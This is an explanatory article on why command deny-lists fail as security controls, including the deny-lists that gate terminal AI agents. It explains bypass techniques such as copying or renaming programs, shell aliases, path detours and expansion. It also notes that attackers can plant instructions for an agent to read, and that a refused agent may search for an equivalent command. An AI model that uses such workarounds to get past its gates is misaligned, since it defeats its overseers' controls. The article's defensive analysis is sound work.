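# Command and pattern deny-lists as security controls: why they fail and what works instead

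## What is a command deny-list, and who relies on one?

A command deny-list is a list of commands, or of text patterns that match commands, that a computer must refuse to run. The computer runs anything else. Administrators have long used such lists to restrict users they only partly trust. More recently, programmers have started writing them for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model composes commands and other software runs them. Deny-lists are appealing because someone can write down the few commands they know would do serious damage and leave everyone free to get on with the rest of their work.

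### From a typed line to a running program

The shell is the program that reads a typed command line. Shells on Linux and similar systems largely follow a standard published by a consortium, The Open Group (2024), which describes the shell's work in seven steps. The shell reads the input and splits it into words and operators (marks such as the semicolon, which separates one command from the next). It groups these into commands. It then replaces certain parts of the words with other text, which is called expansion, and connects the command's input and output to files if the line specifies this. It runs whatever the command names only after these steps. Finally, it usually waits for the command to finish and collects its exit status, a number that indicates success or failure.

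In the line `date -u`, the program `date` prints the current date and time, and `-u` makes it use universal time instead of local time. The shell splits the line into two words. The first is the command name, and the second is an argument, which the shell passes to the program. Since the name contains no slash, the shell checks its built-in commands and any functions the user has defined, then searches the directories listed in the PATH setting until it finds a file named `date`. (If the name contained a slash, the shell would treat it as the location of a file and skip these lookups.) The shell then has the operating system run the file.

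A running program is a process. The shell is a process, and when it starts `date`, `date` becomes its child process. Child processes can have children of their own. `date` doesn't need any, but text editors and build tools often start other programs without anyone typing a command line for them.

A command gate is a check that permits a command, refuses it or sends it for review before it runs. Many gates examine the command line as written, before the shell expands it and searches for the executable file.

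### Two lists, and the command that is on neither

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) defines a deny-rule *r* as a test that takes a command *c* with its arguments *a* and returns true or false. A deny-list *L* is a set of such rules, and the gate refuses the command if *r*(*c*, *a*) is true for at least one *r* in *L*. The definition allows any method of testing, such as comparing the first few words or searching the whole line for a pattern. Both of these methods check the command's text rather than its effects, which are determined only when it runs.

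An allow-list can hold exactly the same rules as a deny-list, but a match permits the command instead of blocking it. A gate's default verdict is what it does with a command that no rule matches. A deny-list lets the command run, while an allow-list refuses it or sends it for review. If an entry is missing from a deny-list, a command that should have been blocked runs, quite possibly without anyone noticing, whereas a missing allow-list entry stops someone's work and that person reports the problem.

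Some software lets users set the default verdict, which applies when no pattern matches. In Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, the default can be to ask for confirmation, allow, or deny, according to its *Tool Permissions* documentation. TanStack, which publishes programming libraries, recommends allowing by default for trusted development work, denying by default for untrusted or production runs, and asking as a middle course.

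Every agent in OpenCode, an open-source tool, starts with a rule that permits every action, and when several rules match, the last one applies. A user who adds a single refusal to these default settings has therefore written a deny-list, perhaps without meaning to. OpenCode's *Permissions* states that the agent asks when no rule matches, but under the default settings every command matches a rule.

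### A filter against "date"

Suppose an administrator wants to stop people running `date`. The administrator puts a filter in front of the shell that refuses any command line containing the word "date" and permits everything else by default.

A command deny-list works as the administrator intended when someone types a listed command directly. For example, if `date` is on the list and a user types `date -u`, the filter finds the word and rejects the line, so the shell never receives it.

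When someone else types `echo save the date`, the filter refuses that too, even though `echo` only prints its arguments and would not run the `date` program.

A cruder filter that looked for the letters `date` anywhere would also block every line containing "update". In a similar example from Zed, a pattern with word boundaries matches `rm`, the command that deletes files, but not "storm". Even with word boundaries, though, a filter for `date` would block `echo save the date`, because `date` is a whole word there. In that line it is text to print, while in `date -u` it names a program. The shell distinguishes the two by working out which word is the command name, but only after the filter has finished.

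### Where command gates are in use

The classic case is sudo, a Unix program that an administrator can use to let other people run particular commands with the administrator's powers. Arch Linux's manual page for the rules file, *sudoers*, contains examples of both lists. An allow-list lets a user named "operator" run backups, kill processes, manage the printers, shut the machine down and run anything in one directory set aside for the purpose. Another rule lets a user named "jill", on the servers, run anything in the directory `/usr/bin/` except the shells and `su`, a command for acting as another user. Since `/usr/bin/` usually holds most of a machine's programs, jill's rule is close to a plain deny-list. The manual page describes exclusions that an administrator subtracts from the set of all commands as "advisory at best".

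Sudo offers the same choice for environment variables, the named settings that a process inherits from its parent. By default, sudo gives the command a fresh, minimal set and adds only the variables that the rules allow. An administrator can switch this off and list the variables to remove instead. Arch Linux recommends keeping the default because nobody can block every variable that might be dangerous.

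A restricted shell enforces a deny-list within the shell itself. Bash, the widely used shell maintained by the GNU project, has a restricted mode that works like normal Bash but blocks certain actions, including changing directory, altering PATH and replacing the shell with another program. GNU presents this deny-list of shell features as only one component of a restricted environment. It recommends that the administrator also set PATH so that users can reach only a few verified commands, which amounts to an allow-list. GNU also notes that modern systems have more secure means of restriction, such as containers.

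Intrusion-detection systems use similar patterns, but they typically raise an alarm when one matches, rather than blocking the command. They search logs or network traffic for text that known attacks leave behind, including command names. If nothing matches, they raise no alarm.

The newest setting is the AI agent that works in a terminal. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and OpenCode all belong here. Such an agent composes its commands as the task unfolds, so nobody can review them in advance, and Chen and Lin describe a common arrangement of three lists for dealing with this:

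1. The gate compares the command with the deny-list. A match ends the matter, and the command does not run.
2. The gate compares what remains with the allow-list. A match runs at once.
3. Everything else falls into an ask-list, which nobody has to write, since it consists of whatever the other two leave over. Here an evaluator decides. Usually that is the user; in some designs it is a second language model.

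Actual products depart from this outline, including in the order they check rules. Anthropic's Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if another rule is more specific. Docker's *Permissions*, which covers agents that users configure with Docker's tools, gives the order as deny, allow, ask. If a user allows all `git` commands (`git` keeps the history of a software project) but wants to be asked before `git push`, which sends work to a shared server, Claude Code asks. Under Docker's order, the broad allow rule matches first and the push goes ahead.

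According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex has no such sequence. If several rules match, the strictest decision applies. Its rules also govern only which commands may run outside the sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on what a process and its children can access. Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, gives its rules numeric priorities. According to Google's *Policy engine*, the matching rule with the highest priority determines whether the agent allows, denies or asks.

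Software vendors, organisations and individual programmers all write these rules. Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` for listing files, that it runs without asking. Anthropic does not let users edit that set, but they can add rules that block a command in it or require approval for it. The University of Vermont's guidance for Claude Code recommends centrally managed deny rules, which users cannot reverse, for files the agent should never touch. Individual programmers write many of the rules and keep their lists alongside the source code. Chen and Lin gathered 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found gaps in most of them.

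Chen and Lin argue that nearly everything in this arrangement depends on the deny-list. They cite a figure that users approve 93% of an agent's requests, and conclude that users approve without thinking, so the ask-list becomes close to a second allow-list. The figure alone doesn't establish this, because a careful reviewer would also approve most requests if most were harmless. The rate at which users approve harmful requests would settle the question. Still, a safeguard that depends on a person reading the fourteenth routine request as closely as the first is weak, so anyone writing a deny-list can reasonably assume that nothing behind it will catch much.

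### Accident or adversary

People ask two quite different things of a deny-list, and a list can be good at one and useless for the other.

One use of a deny-list is to guard against irreversible mistakes by a person or a model. *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's blog post on configuring Claude Code, describes a setup that allows every shell command except those matched by three deny rules, all against wiping the whole file system or the home directory. No rule covers releasing software to the public; the developer relies on the agent not to do so unless asked. The Zed editor has a few built-in rules against recursively deleting the root, home, current or parent directory. No setting can override them, and they account for different ways of ordering and spelling the command's options.

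The other purpose of a deny-list is to stop an adversary. Chen and Lin assume an adversary who wants to do something specific on the machine, such as steal passwords or destroy data, and who can dictate the commands the agent proposes. This is plausible because agents read web pages, documents and other people's code, where an attacker can plant instructions. They also assume that the adversary knows the full deny-list. This follows Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. It is also realistic when the list is in a public project.

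How complete a deny-list must be depends on its purpose. A list meant to prevent accidents needs to cover the usual forms of a mistake. One that stops nine in ten mistakes is still useful, because a gap matters only in the rare case where a mistake takes the missing form. An adversary can choose which form to use, so a single gap may be enough to defeat a list meant to stop attacks.

Two makers of agents treat their own deny rules as guards against accidents, not as security boundaries. Anthropic says a deny or ask rule in Claude Code covers the form of a command that the model usually produces, and that it "isn't a security boundary around the program". Google calls the blocked-command setting in Gemini CLI "not a security mechanism" and advises users to list the commands they permit instead.

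One case fits neither purpose very well. An agent controlled only by its user may have a command refused and try another with the same effect, because it still has to finish the task. It intends no harm and may never have read the list. But unlike a person making a slip, it is searching for a command that works, and a list written to catch slips may not stop it.

The "date" filter works fairly well against accidents. It stops a colleague who types `date` out of habit, though someone who only wanted to print the word will occasionally complain. An adversary who has read the rule only has to find a command that runs the program without containing those four letters in a row.

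## Why does adding rules rarely complete the list?

An administrator who blocks `date` will eventually hear of another command that shows the date. Adding a rule for each such command would complete the list if there were only a few, but there are usually a great many, and nobody has an inventory of them.

### One effect, many texts

A rule tests what a command looks like, but its author cares about what the command does. Even a rule that blocks `date` could be meant either to stop a faulty program from running or to keep exam candidates from finding out the time. Users have many more ways around the same rule in the exam case, because calendar programs show today's date, most programming languages have a function that returns it, and the operating system stamps it on every new file. Chen and Lin point out that a bypass needs no flaw in any program and can be an ordinary command doing what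 its makers designed it to do.

A rule doesn't record which effect its author meant to block, so anyone judging a list has to guess. Chen and Lin assume that list authors want to block the effects of the commands they list. If a list names several programs that print a file of secret settings, they infer that its author wants to stop that file from being printed. They give two reasons. An author who cares about an effect will probably have listed at least one command that causes it, and authors keep their lists narrow because broad ones interfere with work. The second reason is weaker for crude patterns. For example, the `date` filter also blocks `echo save the date`, though the administrator presumably doesn't object to printing those words.

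### What a complete list would be

Chen and Lin call a command's effect an operation and define it as a change in the state of some part of the machine, such as its file system. The operation is a function *o* that maps the state *s* before the command to the state *s′* = *o*(*s*) after it. Two commands that work quite differently inside can therefore perform the same operation.

For a given machine and effect, let *W* be the set of all commands that produce the effect, and let *D* be the set of all commands that the deny-list refuses. In both sets, a command includes its arguments.

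- The list fully blocks the effect if *W* has at least one member and every member of *W* is also in *D*, or *W* ⊆ *D*.
- The list incompletely blocks the effect if *D* contains some members of *W* but not all of them.
- The bypasses are the members of *W* that are not in *D*, or *W* \ *D*.

Chen and Lin's formula for full blocking contains a stray negation sign, but their explanation in words agrees with this definition. They exclude an effect if *D* contains no member of *W*, since the list's author presumably never meant to block it. For example, a list with no rule against reading a project's README file isn't faulty for letting people read it.

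Each new rule enlarges *D*. Refusing every command would make *D* large enough, but then nobody could work. The hard part is covering *W* without covering much else, when the author has never seen *W* written out. *W* also differs between machines and can grow whenever someone installs software, so a list that was complete when its author tested it may be incomplete after a software update.

### The odds of listing everything

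Suppose there are 200 ways to produce an effect. Suppose also that the author is careful enough to list each one with probability 0.99, and that whether the author remembers one way has no bearing on whether the author remembers another. The chance of listing all 200 is then

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134,

or about 13%. On average, such an author misses two. The figure of 200 is only an illustration, though it isn't far-fetched: Chen and Lin found that lists meant to stop file reading on a standard Linux system lacked 217 commands on average.

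The table below gives the chance of a complete list for other numbers of ways and other degrees of care.

| Ways to produce the effect | Author lists each with probability 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 13% | 82% |
| 500 | below 0.001% | 0.7% | 61% |

To have a 95% chance of covering all 200 ways, the author could miss no more than about one in every 3,900 on average. Few people can recall anything that reliably, let alone a directory of programs they mostly never use.

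The calculation assumes that omissions are independent, which they surely aren't. Someone who has never heard of a family of programs will miss the whole family, while someone who knows it may cover every member with one pattern. Such clustering makes complete lists more common. If every author either remembered all 200 ways or forgot all 200, each way could still have a 99% chance of being listed, and 99% of lists would be complete. But omissions could also be spread so that every list misses at least one way. The 99% figure alone therefore allows the chance of a complete list to be anywhere from zero to 99%, so the 13% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for real lists.

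Clustering still leaves an average of two omissions per list, though. Fewer lists are incomplete, but the incomplete ones have more gaps, which makes a gap in them easier to find.

The calculation also assumes that every way is equally likely to make the list, which overstates the chance of a complete list because people know some commands much better than others. Suppose the author always remembers 196 of the ways but remembers each of the other four only half the time. The average is still 99%, but the chance of a complete list falls to (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. In general, if omissions are independent and the average stays fixed, a complete list is most likely when all the chances are equal.

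Two obscure omissions in 200 hardly matter if the list only has to catch accidents, but they are all an adversary needs.

### No checker is right about every program

For programs in general, no checker can refuse every member of *W* and nothing else, even if it analyzes what each command would do instead of matching its text against a list.

Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist, gave a short proof of this for computer viruses. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. The proof appears in an earlier text, Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. It works equally well for running `date`:

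1. Suppose there is a checker that takes the text of any program and always answers correctly whether that program will run `date`.
2. Write a program that gives its own text to the checker and waits for the answer.
3. If the answer is yes, the program stops without running `date`. If the answer is no, it runs `date`.
4. Both answers are wrong, so the checker in step 1 cannot exist.

No checker can be right about every program, even if we exclude programs that consult the checker in order to contradict it. This follows from a more general result that the mathematician H. G. Rice had published three decades earlier.

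In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) considered programs that list whole numbers, possibly without end. Rice proved that for any property that some of the resulting sets have and others lack, such as containing the number 7, no general method can decide for every such program whether its set has the property. The modern form of the theorem covers any property of what programs compute, as opposed to how they are written, that some programs have and others lack.

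The usual proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure answers this correctly for every program. For any program *P* that only calculates and never runs `date`, there is a program *Q* that carries out *P* and then runs `date`. *Q* runs `date` exactly when *P* finishes, so a checker that could always tell whether a program runs `date` could also solve the halting problem. Such a checker therefore can't exist. *Q* doesn't consult the checker, so the difficulty isn't limited to programs designed to contradict it.

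A less ambitious checker might only test whether a new program does the same thing as one already on the list. Cohen showed that this is also impossible in general. Suppose two programs each run the checker to test whether they are equivalent. If it reports that they are, one prints 1 and the other prints 0. If it reports that they aren't, neither prints anything, so they behave identically. The checker is wrong either way. In their review of such results, Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list matching malicious programs against a set of templates as an undecidable problem. A deny-list that compared effects would have to do something close to this.

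This reasoning about programs largely applies to the command lines that a gate reads, because a shell command line can contain loops and conditions, and it can pass text to an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions given to it as data. Cohen wrote in 1987 that there is no fundamental distinction between data and program, because information has meaning only in how it is interpreted. If a gate lets a command pass arbitrary text to an interpreter, judging the command's effect means judging the effect of an arbitrary program.

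### What the proofs leave open

The coverage arithmetic explains most deny-list failures better than Rice's theorem does. The theorem rules out a method that is right about every program, but most real lists fall far short of that limit. They miss commands whose effects anyone could have learned from the manual.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a finite set of commands. If a machine accepts only forty fixed command lines, with no free choice of arguments, a person can study and correctly sort all forty. Rice noted that special methods exist for particular functions. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers either, because their memory is finite and a checker could in principle work through every state a program might reach. This is impractical because there are 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 4,000 bytes, the upper limit Cohen gave for some of his experimental viruses,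 not counting the states each can pass through.

The proofs don't rule out detecting a particular virus. Cohen's simplest example puts the line "1234567" at the start of every file it infects. He describes a replacement for the system's run command that stops this virus completely by refusing any file that starts with that line. But he observes that an attacker who knew about the check could shorten the line to "123456", and the altered virus would do the same damage without matching the check. Cohen's other example inserts random, harmless statements between its own, so its text changes each time it copies itself, without anyone editing it.

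A checker can also avoid letting any harmful command through by refusing every command it can't prove harmless, though it will sometimes block a harmless one. *D* then contains all of *W* and some other commands. Rice's theorem allows this, and some designs accept the extra refusals for the sake of safety. An ordinary deny-list instead allows every command that its rules don't match, so it can let harmful ones through.

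Another approach is to watch what a program does instead of predicting it. Cohen argued that this doesn't help if the aim is to separate viruses precisely from everything else. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, counts as a virus under his definition when someone uses it to compile a new version of itself. Whether a run is an attack depends on the input, and judging the input leads back to the original problem. But his argument is about telling good uses of an action from bad ones. The administrator doesn't need to predict anything to stop `date` from starting at all, because the operating system can refuse when a program tries to start it.

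### "Enumerating badness"

Security practitioners reached a similar conclusion by counting. In 2005 Marcus Ranum, who designed firewalls (systems that filter network traffic), attacked the practice of listing known threats, which he called "enumerating badness". His essay circulated widely. Schneier (2005) shared it with his readers in *Marcus Ranum's "The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security"*, and SamT (2010), in *Easy Read*, reposted it to a discussion group.

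Ranum thought that blocking known attacks one by one had made sense when there were about fifteen well-known ways to break into a network. By the time he wrote, a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and he cited industry estimates of 200 to 700 new threats each month. He had about 30 legitimate programs on his own machine, or one for every 2,500 viruses, and he thought it absurd to track the longer list. He had made the mistake himself in 1994, when he wrote software to search a firewall's logs for signs of trouble. His first version looked for entries he knew to be bad. The second discarded entries he knew to be uninteresting and reported the rest, which included errors he would never have thought to look for.

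Ranum expected executives to object that their networks were too complicated for anyone to list every legitimate program. He answered that an executive who doesn't know what the company's computers are running can't plan for capacity or disasters either. That reply works well for programs installed on office machines, but less well for commands. Thirty programs make a short list, but a programmer or an AI agent may combine a few dozen programs with thousands of different arguments in a week. Ranum also compared the world's viruses with one man's software, which makes the ratio look as lopsided as possible. His argument doesn't depend on the ratio, though, because someone writing an allow-list can at least look at what they use, whereas a deny-list requires them to anticipate what other people will invent.

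Ranum's critics mostly agreed with him about deny-lists. Miessler, in *Markus Ranum an Idealist to a Fault*, had "major issues" with the essay but thought that allowing only what is good on a system was a great idea. Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* accepts deny-lists "in helper roles for spot fixes" but calls them fatally flawed as the main defence.

The Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software and hardware insecure, also has an entry for protections that rely on an incomplete deny-list. *CWE-184*, called "Incomplete Blacklist" until 2020, attributes the mistake to developers who list only the best-known bad inputs, often as a quick fix that leaves the underlying fault in place. One of its examples is a web application that rejected addresses starting with "http" and "https" but not "ftp". Another is a list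 of shell special characters that omits one because only one shell treats it as special.

MITRE notes that common attacks may fail against a product that relies on a deny-list, while minor variations succeed. This makes deny-lists hard to test, because testers try well-known attacks, which the list's author has already included, and the list passes. MITRE advises using deny-lists only to detect suspicious activity, and relying for protection on mechanisms that recognise acceptable input.

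Antivirus software is the obvious counterexample. For decades it has relied on signatures, patterns taken from known malware, and they still stop a lot of ordinary malware. Ranum's figure of 75,000 viruses can be used against his own argument, because each entry was a virus that the package could catch. Every unaltered copy of a known virus matches the same signature, and many attackers send copies in bulk without checking what each victim has installed. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, accepts that virus detection is unsolvable in general but argues for seeking solutions that work well in practice.

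Much of this defence of signatures, though fair, doesn't apply to command deny-lists. An antivirus company has staff who collect new samples, and it can send a signature to all its customers after the first victims report an infection. The author of a project's deny-list usually has neither the staff nor the reports. An agent's commands also aren't bulk copies that a single signature could match.

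## Why does blocking a name fail to block the program?

Even if the administrator knew every program that shows the date, a list of their names would be incomplete, because one program can have many names. A name is a label for a file, and anyone who can create files can usually add another. The behavior the administrator wants to block comes from the file's contents, which work the same way under any name. Having several names for one program or file is called aliasing.

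### How a program gets several names

Every file has several names because more than one path, or route through the directories, leads to it. `date` is usually in `/usr/bin`, so `/usr/bin/date` runs it from anywhere and `./date` runs it from inside that directory. A path can also go up a directory and back down repeatedly. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, a paper on checking shell programs before they run, note that arbitrarily many path strings can refer to the same location.

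A filter that blocks any line containing "date" still catches paths such as `/usr/bin/date`. If the administrator blocks only lines whose first word is exactly `date`, so that `echo save the date` can run, the filter also allows `/usr/bin/date`.

A check can handle detours in a path by reducing the path to its canonical form, the one standard spelling among all equivalents, before comparing it. Lazarek and colleagues discuss a bug in the Linux updater for Steam, a games store, in which an empty setting turned a command to clear Steam's own folder into one to delete every file the user could modify. In the fix they call safe, the script reduces the folder's path to its canonical form and deletes nothing if the result is the root directory, which contains all the others.

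Checking canonical paths doesn't help with copies. If a user copies the `date` program to a file called `today`, the filter allows `./today -u`, which prints the time. The filter would block a copy command containing the word "date", but it only checks commands sent through it. The user may have made the copy in a graphical file manager, brought it from another machine, or had it before the filter existed.

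A link gives a file another name without copying its contents. A symbolic link is a small file that holds the path of another file. A hard link is a second directory entry for the same file, and neither entry is the original. In *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts*, Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2017) examined the scripts that install and remove software on Debian, a Linux system. They found that 596 of the 605 link-making commands created symbolic links, and used this to justify a simplified model in which each file has only one place. That is reasonable for checking scripts written in good faith, but someone evading a rule can choose a hard link. Many Linux systems stop ordinary users from making hard links to other people's files unless they can modify them, but copying a file only requires permission to read it.

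Users can also add names inside the shell. A shell alias is a word that the shell replaces with other text when it appears as a command name. If the user's startup file contains `alias now=date`, typing `now -u` runs `date -u`. A shell function gives a name to a group of commands. Bash normally applies aliases only in interactive sessions, so they matter less for an agent that starts a fresh shell for each command, but functions work in both interactive and non-interactive sessions.

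People often rename commands like this. *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization* (2020) collected 2,204,199 alias definitions from 138,112 public code repositories. The researchers looked for files likely to contain aliases, so the count doesn't measure what share of users define them. But with so many aliases in public code, an unfamiliar command name is not by itself a sign of an attack.

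A user can make `date` run a different program by putting a personal directory first in the PATH setting. A rule that denies `date` may then block a harmless script with that name, and a rule that allows `date` may let an unknown program run.

Some systems pack several tools into one file. BusyBox, common on small devices, contains versions of `date` and many other utilities. It chooses which one to run from the name used to start it or from its first argument. Renaming one of its links to an unknown word usually breaks the tool, but a user can still run `busybox date`. A rule that blocks `date` by checking only the first word won't match that command, and blocking the BusyBox file itself would block every other tool in it.

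Macs and Windows machines normally ignore capitalisation in file names, so a case-sensitive filter can miss a capitalised name that still refers to the same program.

### Sudo and "everything except"

In sudo's rules file, an administrator can grant a user all commands and then exclude some with an exclamation mark. Sudo checks the command after the user's shell has processed the line, which rules out many tricks with the text, but the exclusions still fail. Arch Linux warns that a user can copy an excluded program to a different name and run the copy, which the rule permits because it matches no exclusion. The user could also write a new program that opens a shell with the administrator's powers, or start such a shell from a permitted editor, though sudo has separate controls for the editor case.

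Restricting the grant to one directory gives only limited protection. The manual's user "jill" has a rule that covers only `/usr/bin/`, so she can't use it to run a copy of a blocked program from her home directory. But `/usr/bin/` normally contains `cp`, which she can run with the administrator's powers to put the copy there.

Administrators were discussing the problem by 2002. In *the !*, Long (2002) asked sudo's mailing list whether users could get around an exclusion by copying the command, as a security document from outside the project claimed. Long's own list needed eight entries to exclude four shells, because each shell was listed at two locations. Long didn't report that anyone had got around the list.

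In *sudoers question*, Hall (2004) describes giving developers every command except those on a list, which included eight shells in `/bin`. Some developers ran a shell called zsh from another directory, and others copied their preferred shell to a local directory and ran it from there. Sudo allowed both. Hall had expected the entry for zsh to cover "ALL instances of zsh", but it covered only one location. This is one administrator's account, so it doesn't show how common the problem was, but it does show that ordinary users could get around the list by copying a file. Hall doesn't call them attackers, and some may just have wanted the shell they were used to.

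Auditors now check for such rules automatically. ATO Pathways' *Don't define allowed commands in sudoers by means of exclusion* rates them medium severity and offers no automatic fix, because an exclusion suggests the administrator designed the permissions badly. Deleting the exclusion from a rule that allows everything except shells would allow shells too, so a fix requires someone who knows which commands the user needs.

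The audit rule is stricter than the manual because it forbids every exclusion. An example from Arch Linux lets a user change any password except that of "root", the administrator's account. This sudo entry permits one program with one simple argument, then excludes a single value of that argument. A renamed copy of the password program doesn't help the user, because sudo runs only what the entry permits.

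Even so, the excluded argument can have aliases. The manual mentions that "root" and "toor" can share a user ID. On a system with both, an exclusion that lists only "root" would miss "toor".

Patterns can make exclusions even weaker. Since version 1.9.10, sudo has accepted regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, in place of a program's path, but it can't match them against relative paths. If an administrator used one to exclude `/usr/bin/date`, a user could move to `/usr/bin` and run `./date`. Arch Linux strongly discourages such exclusions. The same mismatch does little harm in a rule that grants a command, because sudo refuses the relative path and the user has to type the full one.

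### When an alias decides what a script means

Shell aliases cause a further problem for tools that read a whole script before it runs. An alias can change the structure of a command as well as the program it names, because the shell replaces aliases after it splits the line into words but before it applies the grammar. Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen quote this rule from the shell standard in *aliases.ml*, a source file of their shell parser Morbig.

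Jeannerod and colleagues give a short script that runs an arbitrary program, then defines the alias `x` one way if the program succeeds and another way if it fails. The next line starts with `x`, and it is a valid loop under one definition and a syntax error under the other. To know which, a parser would have to predict whether the program succeeds, and no general method can do that. They conclude that lexical analysis, the division of a script into meaningful units, is undecidable for unrestricted shell scripts.

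They argue from this example and don't give a formal proof, though one would follow easily from the halting problem. They say the problem becomes decidable if scripts use `alias` only at the top level, outside conditions and loops. Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen (2018) accordingly claim in *Morbig* to parse only a "well-defined and realistic subset" of the language. According to Debian's *morbig(1)*, the parser carries out alias commands at the top level and reports an error if it finds one inside a condition or loop.

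This restriction rarely matters for the scripts they studied. An early version of the parser handled 99.88% of 31,521 Debian scripts, and `alias` appeared only twice in them, both times at the top level. The sample is less varied than its size suggests. *Mining Debian Maintainer Scripts* (Jeannerod and Treinen, 2018) reports that in a later collection, only 10,737 of 31,302 scripts were even partly written by hand. More importantly, the people who wrote the scripts had no reason to confuse a parser, whereas an adversary would, and could put an alias wherever it did the most damage.

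The result applies to parsing complete scripts in advance. A gate built into the shell may still handle aliases, because it can look up the ones in force when each command arrives. A gate outside the shell usually has only the text. It can still reject what it can't parse, as Morbig does. That is safe, but it abandons a deny-list's usual default of allowing anything not listed.

### Five ways to identify a program

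Instead of its name, a rule can identify a program by something harder to change:

- A resolved path is what remains after the system has searched PATH, removed detours and followed symbolic links.
- A fingerprint is a fixed-length number calculated from a file's contents, in such a way that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same number.
- A publisher's signature is a cryptographic mark showing that a particular publisher approved the file's contents.
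- A label is a tag that the file system stores with the file, such as those used by SELinux, a security system for Linux.

| Identifier | Aliases it closes | Aliases it leaves | After the program is updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None | All | Rule still matches |
| Resolved path | Relative paths, detours, symbolic links | Copies, hard links | Still matches if the file stays in the same place |
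| Fingerprint | All paths and links, exact copies | Altered copies, other versions | Stops matching |
| Publisher's signature | All paths and links, copies that keep the signature | Copies without the signature, versions from other publishers | Still matches if the publisher signs the new version with the same identity |
| Label | All paths and links | Copies that don't keep the label | Still matches if the installer gives the new file the same label |

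Shell aliases and functions aren't in the table because their effect depends on when the check happens. If the operating system checks a program as it starts, the shell has already resolved them, so any of the five identifiers applies to the actual program.

Copying a program is the main way around a rule that blocks it by label. Under SELinux, a new copy usually takes a label based on the directory it is in, while a hard link keeps the original label because it is the same file. A rule against the label on `date` therefore doesn't block an ordinary copy in the user's home directory. An administrator can block such copies by forbidding users to run any file with the home-directory label, but that amounts to an allow-list of places from which programs may run.

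Signatures are better for permitting programs than for blocking them. A user can often evade a rule that blocks a publisher by stripping the signature from a copy of the program. Under a rule that permits the publisher's programs, the stripped copy doesn't match and so doesn't run. But unless that rule also specifies the product and version, it permits everything the publisher has signed, including old versions with known faults. Such rules are also less useful on Linux, where distributors mostly sign whole packages rather than the individual programs in them.

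A file's resolved path, fingerprint and label can't distinguish between the tools it contains. BusyBox, for example, puts many tools in one file, so a rule against its `date` must also check the name or argument that selects the tool.

According to Arch Linux, users who can modify a program may be able to replace it after sudo has checked its fingerprint but before it runs. To prevent this, the system has to run the same open file it checked instead of looking up the path again. Sudo can do this only where the operating system supports it.

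### Why fingerprints belong on allow-lists

Any change to a file changes its fingerprint, so a deny-list of fingerprints lets the changed file through. Linux generally ignores extra bytes at the end of a program file, so a copy of `date` with four bytes added still tells the time. Those four bytes can take 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different values, and practically every one gives a different fingerprint. A deny-list would need an entry for each, and even then it wouldn't block a copy with five bytes added.

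An adversary can escape a deny-list of fingerprints by changing one byte of the program. An allow-list needs only one entry, for the version the administrator has approved. To get another program past it, the adversary would have to make a file with the same fingerprint. With a sound 256-bit method, that would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts on average, far more than any computer could make.

Sudo has supported fingerprints since version 1.8.7, and Arch Linux's example uses one on an allow-list. The user "operator" may run a backup script as administrator, but operator can also change files in the script's directory. The fingerprint prevents operator from replacing the script's contents and running the new version as administrator, because sudo refuses to run the script if it has changed.

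When a new version of `date` arrives, its fingerprint no longer matches the one on a deny-list, so the program runs again. With an allow-list, the new version doesn't run until someone approves it, even if it is an urgent security fix. This can be a nuisance on a machine that updates hundreds of programs a month, though the administrator can have the update system add new fingerprints automatically. The list then depends on the update system being trustworthy.

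## How does the text a filter reads differ from the command that runs?

Even if every program had only one name, a filter for "date" could still fail. It reads the line someone typed, but the operating system runs the command the shell produces from that line. The shell rewrites the line in several steps, and the program's name may not appear until some of them are done.

### What the shell does to a line

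Most of the rewriting happens during expansion, which The Open Group's standard divides into smaller steps. A text filter checks the command before any of the steps below.

1. The shell splits the text into words and operators, together called tokens. It substitutes nothing yet, and quotation marks stay in the words.
2. It replaces any alias in the command position.
3. The shell carries out the expansions. It replaces variables with their values, nested commands with their output, arithmetic with its result, and a leading tilde with the path of a home directory.
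4. Unless an expansion was inside double quotes, the shell splits its result into separate words, normally at spaces, tabs and line ends. This is field splitting.
5. The shell replaces patterns such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files.
6. It removes the quotation marks and backslashes that did the quoting in the original line.
7. It sets up input and output, then finds the program and runs it.

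Suppose a user's startup file sets the variable `clock` to `date -r` and makes `show` an alias for `$clock`. On most Linux systems, `date -r` prints the time a file last changed. The current directory contains `report.txt` and no other file starting with "rep". The user types `show rep* "+%H:%M"`, where the quoted part limits the output to hours and minutes.

| Stage | What the shell has |
|---|---|
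| Text as typed | `show rep* "+%H:%M"` |
| After splitting into tokens | `show`, `rep*`, `"+%H:%M"` |
| After alias replacement | `$clock`, `rep*`, `"+%H:%M"` |
| After the expansions | `date -r`, `rep*`, `"+%H:%M"` |
| After field splitting | `date`, `-r`, `rep*`, `"+%H:%M"` |
| After file-name matching | `date`, `-r`, `report.txt`, `"+%H:%M"` |
| After quote removal | `date`, `-r`, `report.txt`, `+%H:%M` |
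| Execution | The file `/usr/bin/date`, with the last three words as arguments |

The filter permits the line because it reads only the first row, which doesn't contain "date". To predict what will run, it would need the alias, the variable's value, the directory's contents and the PATH setting, none of which is in the typed text.

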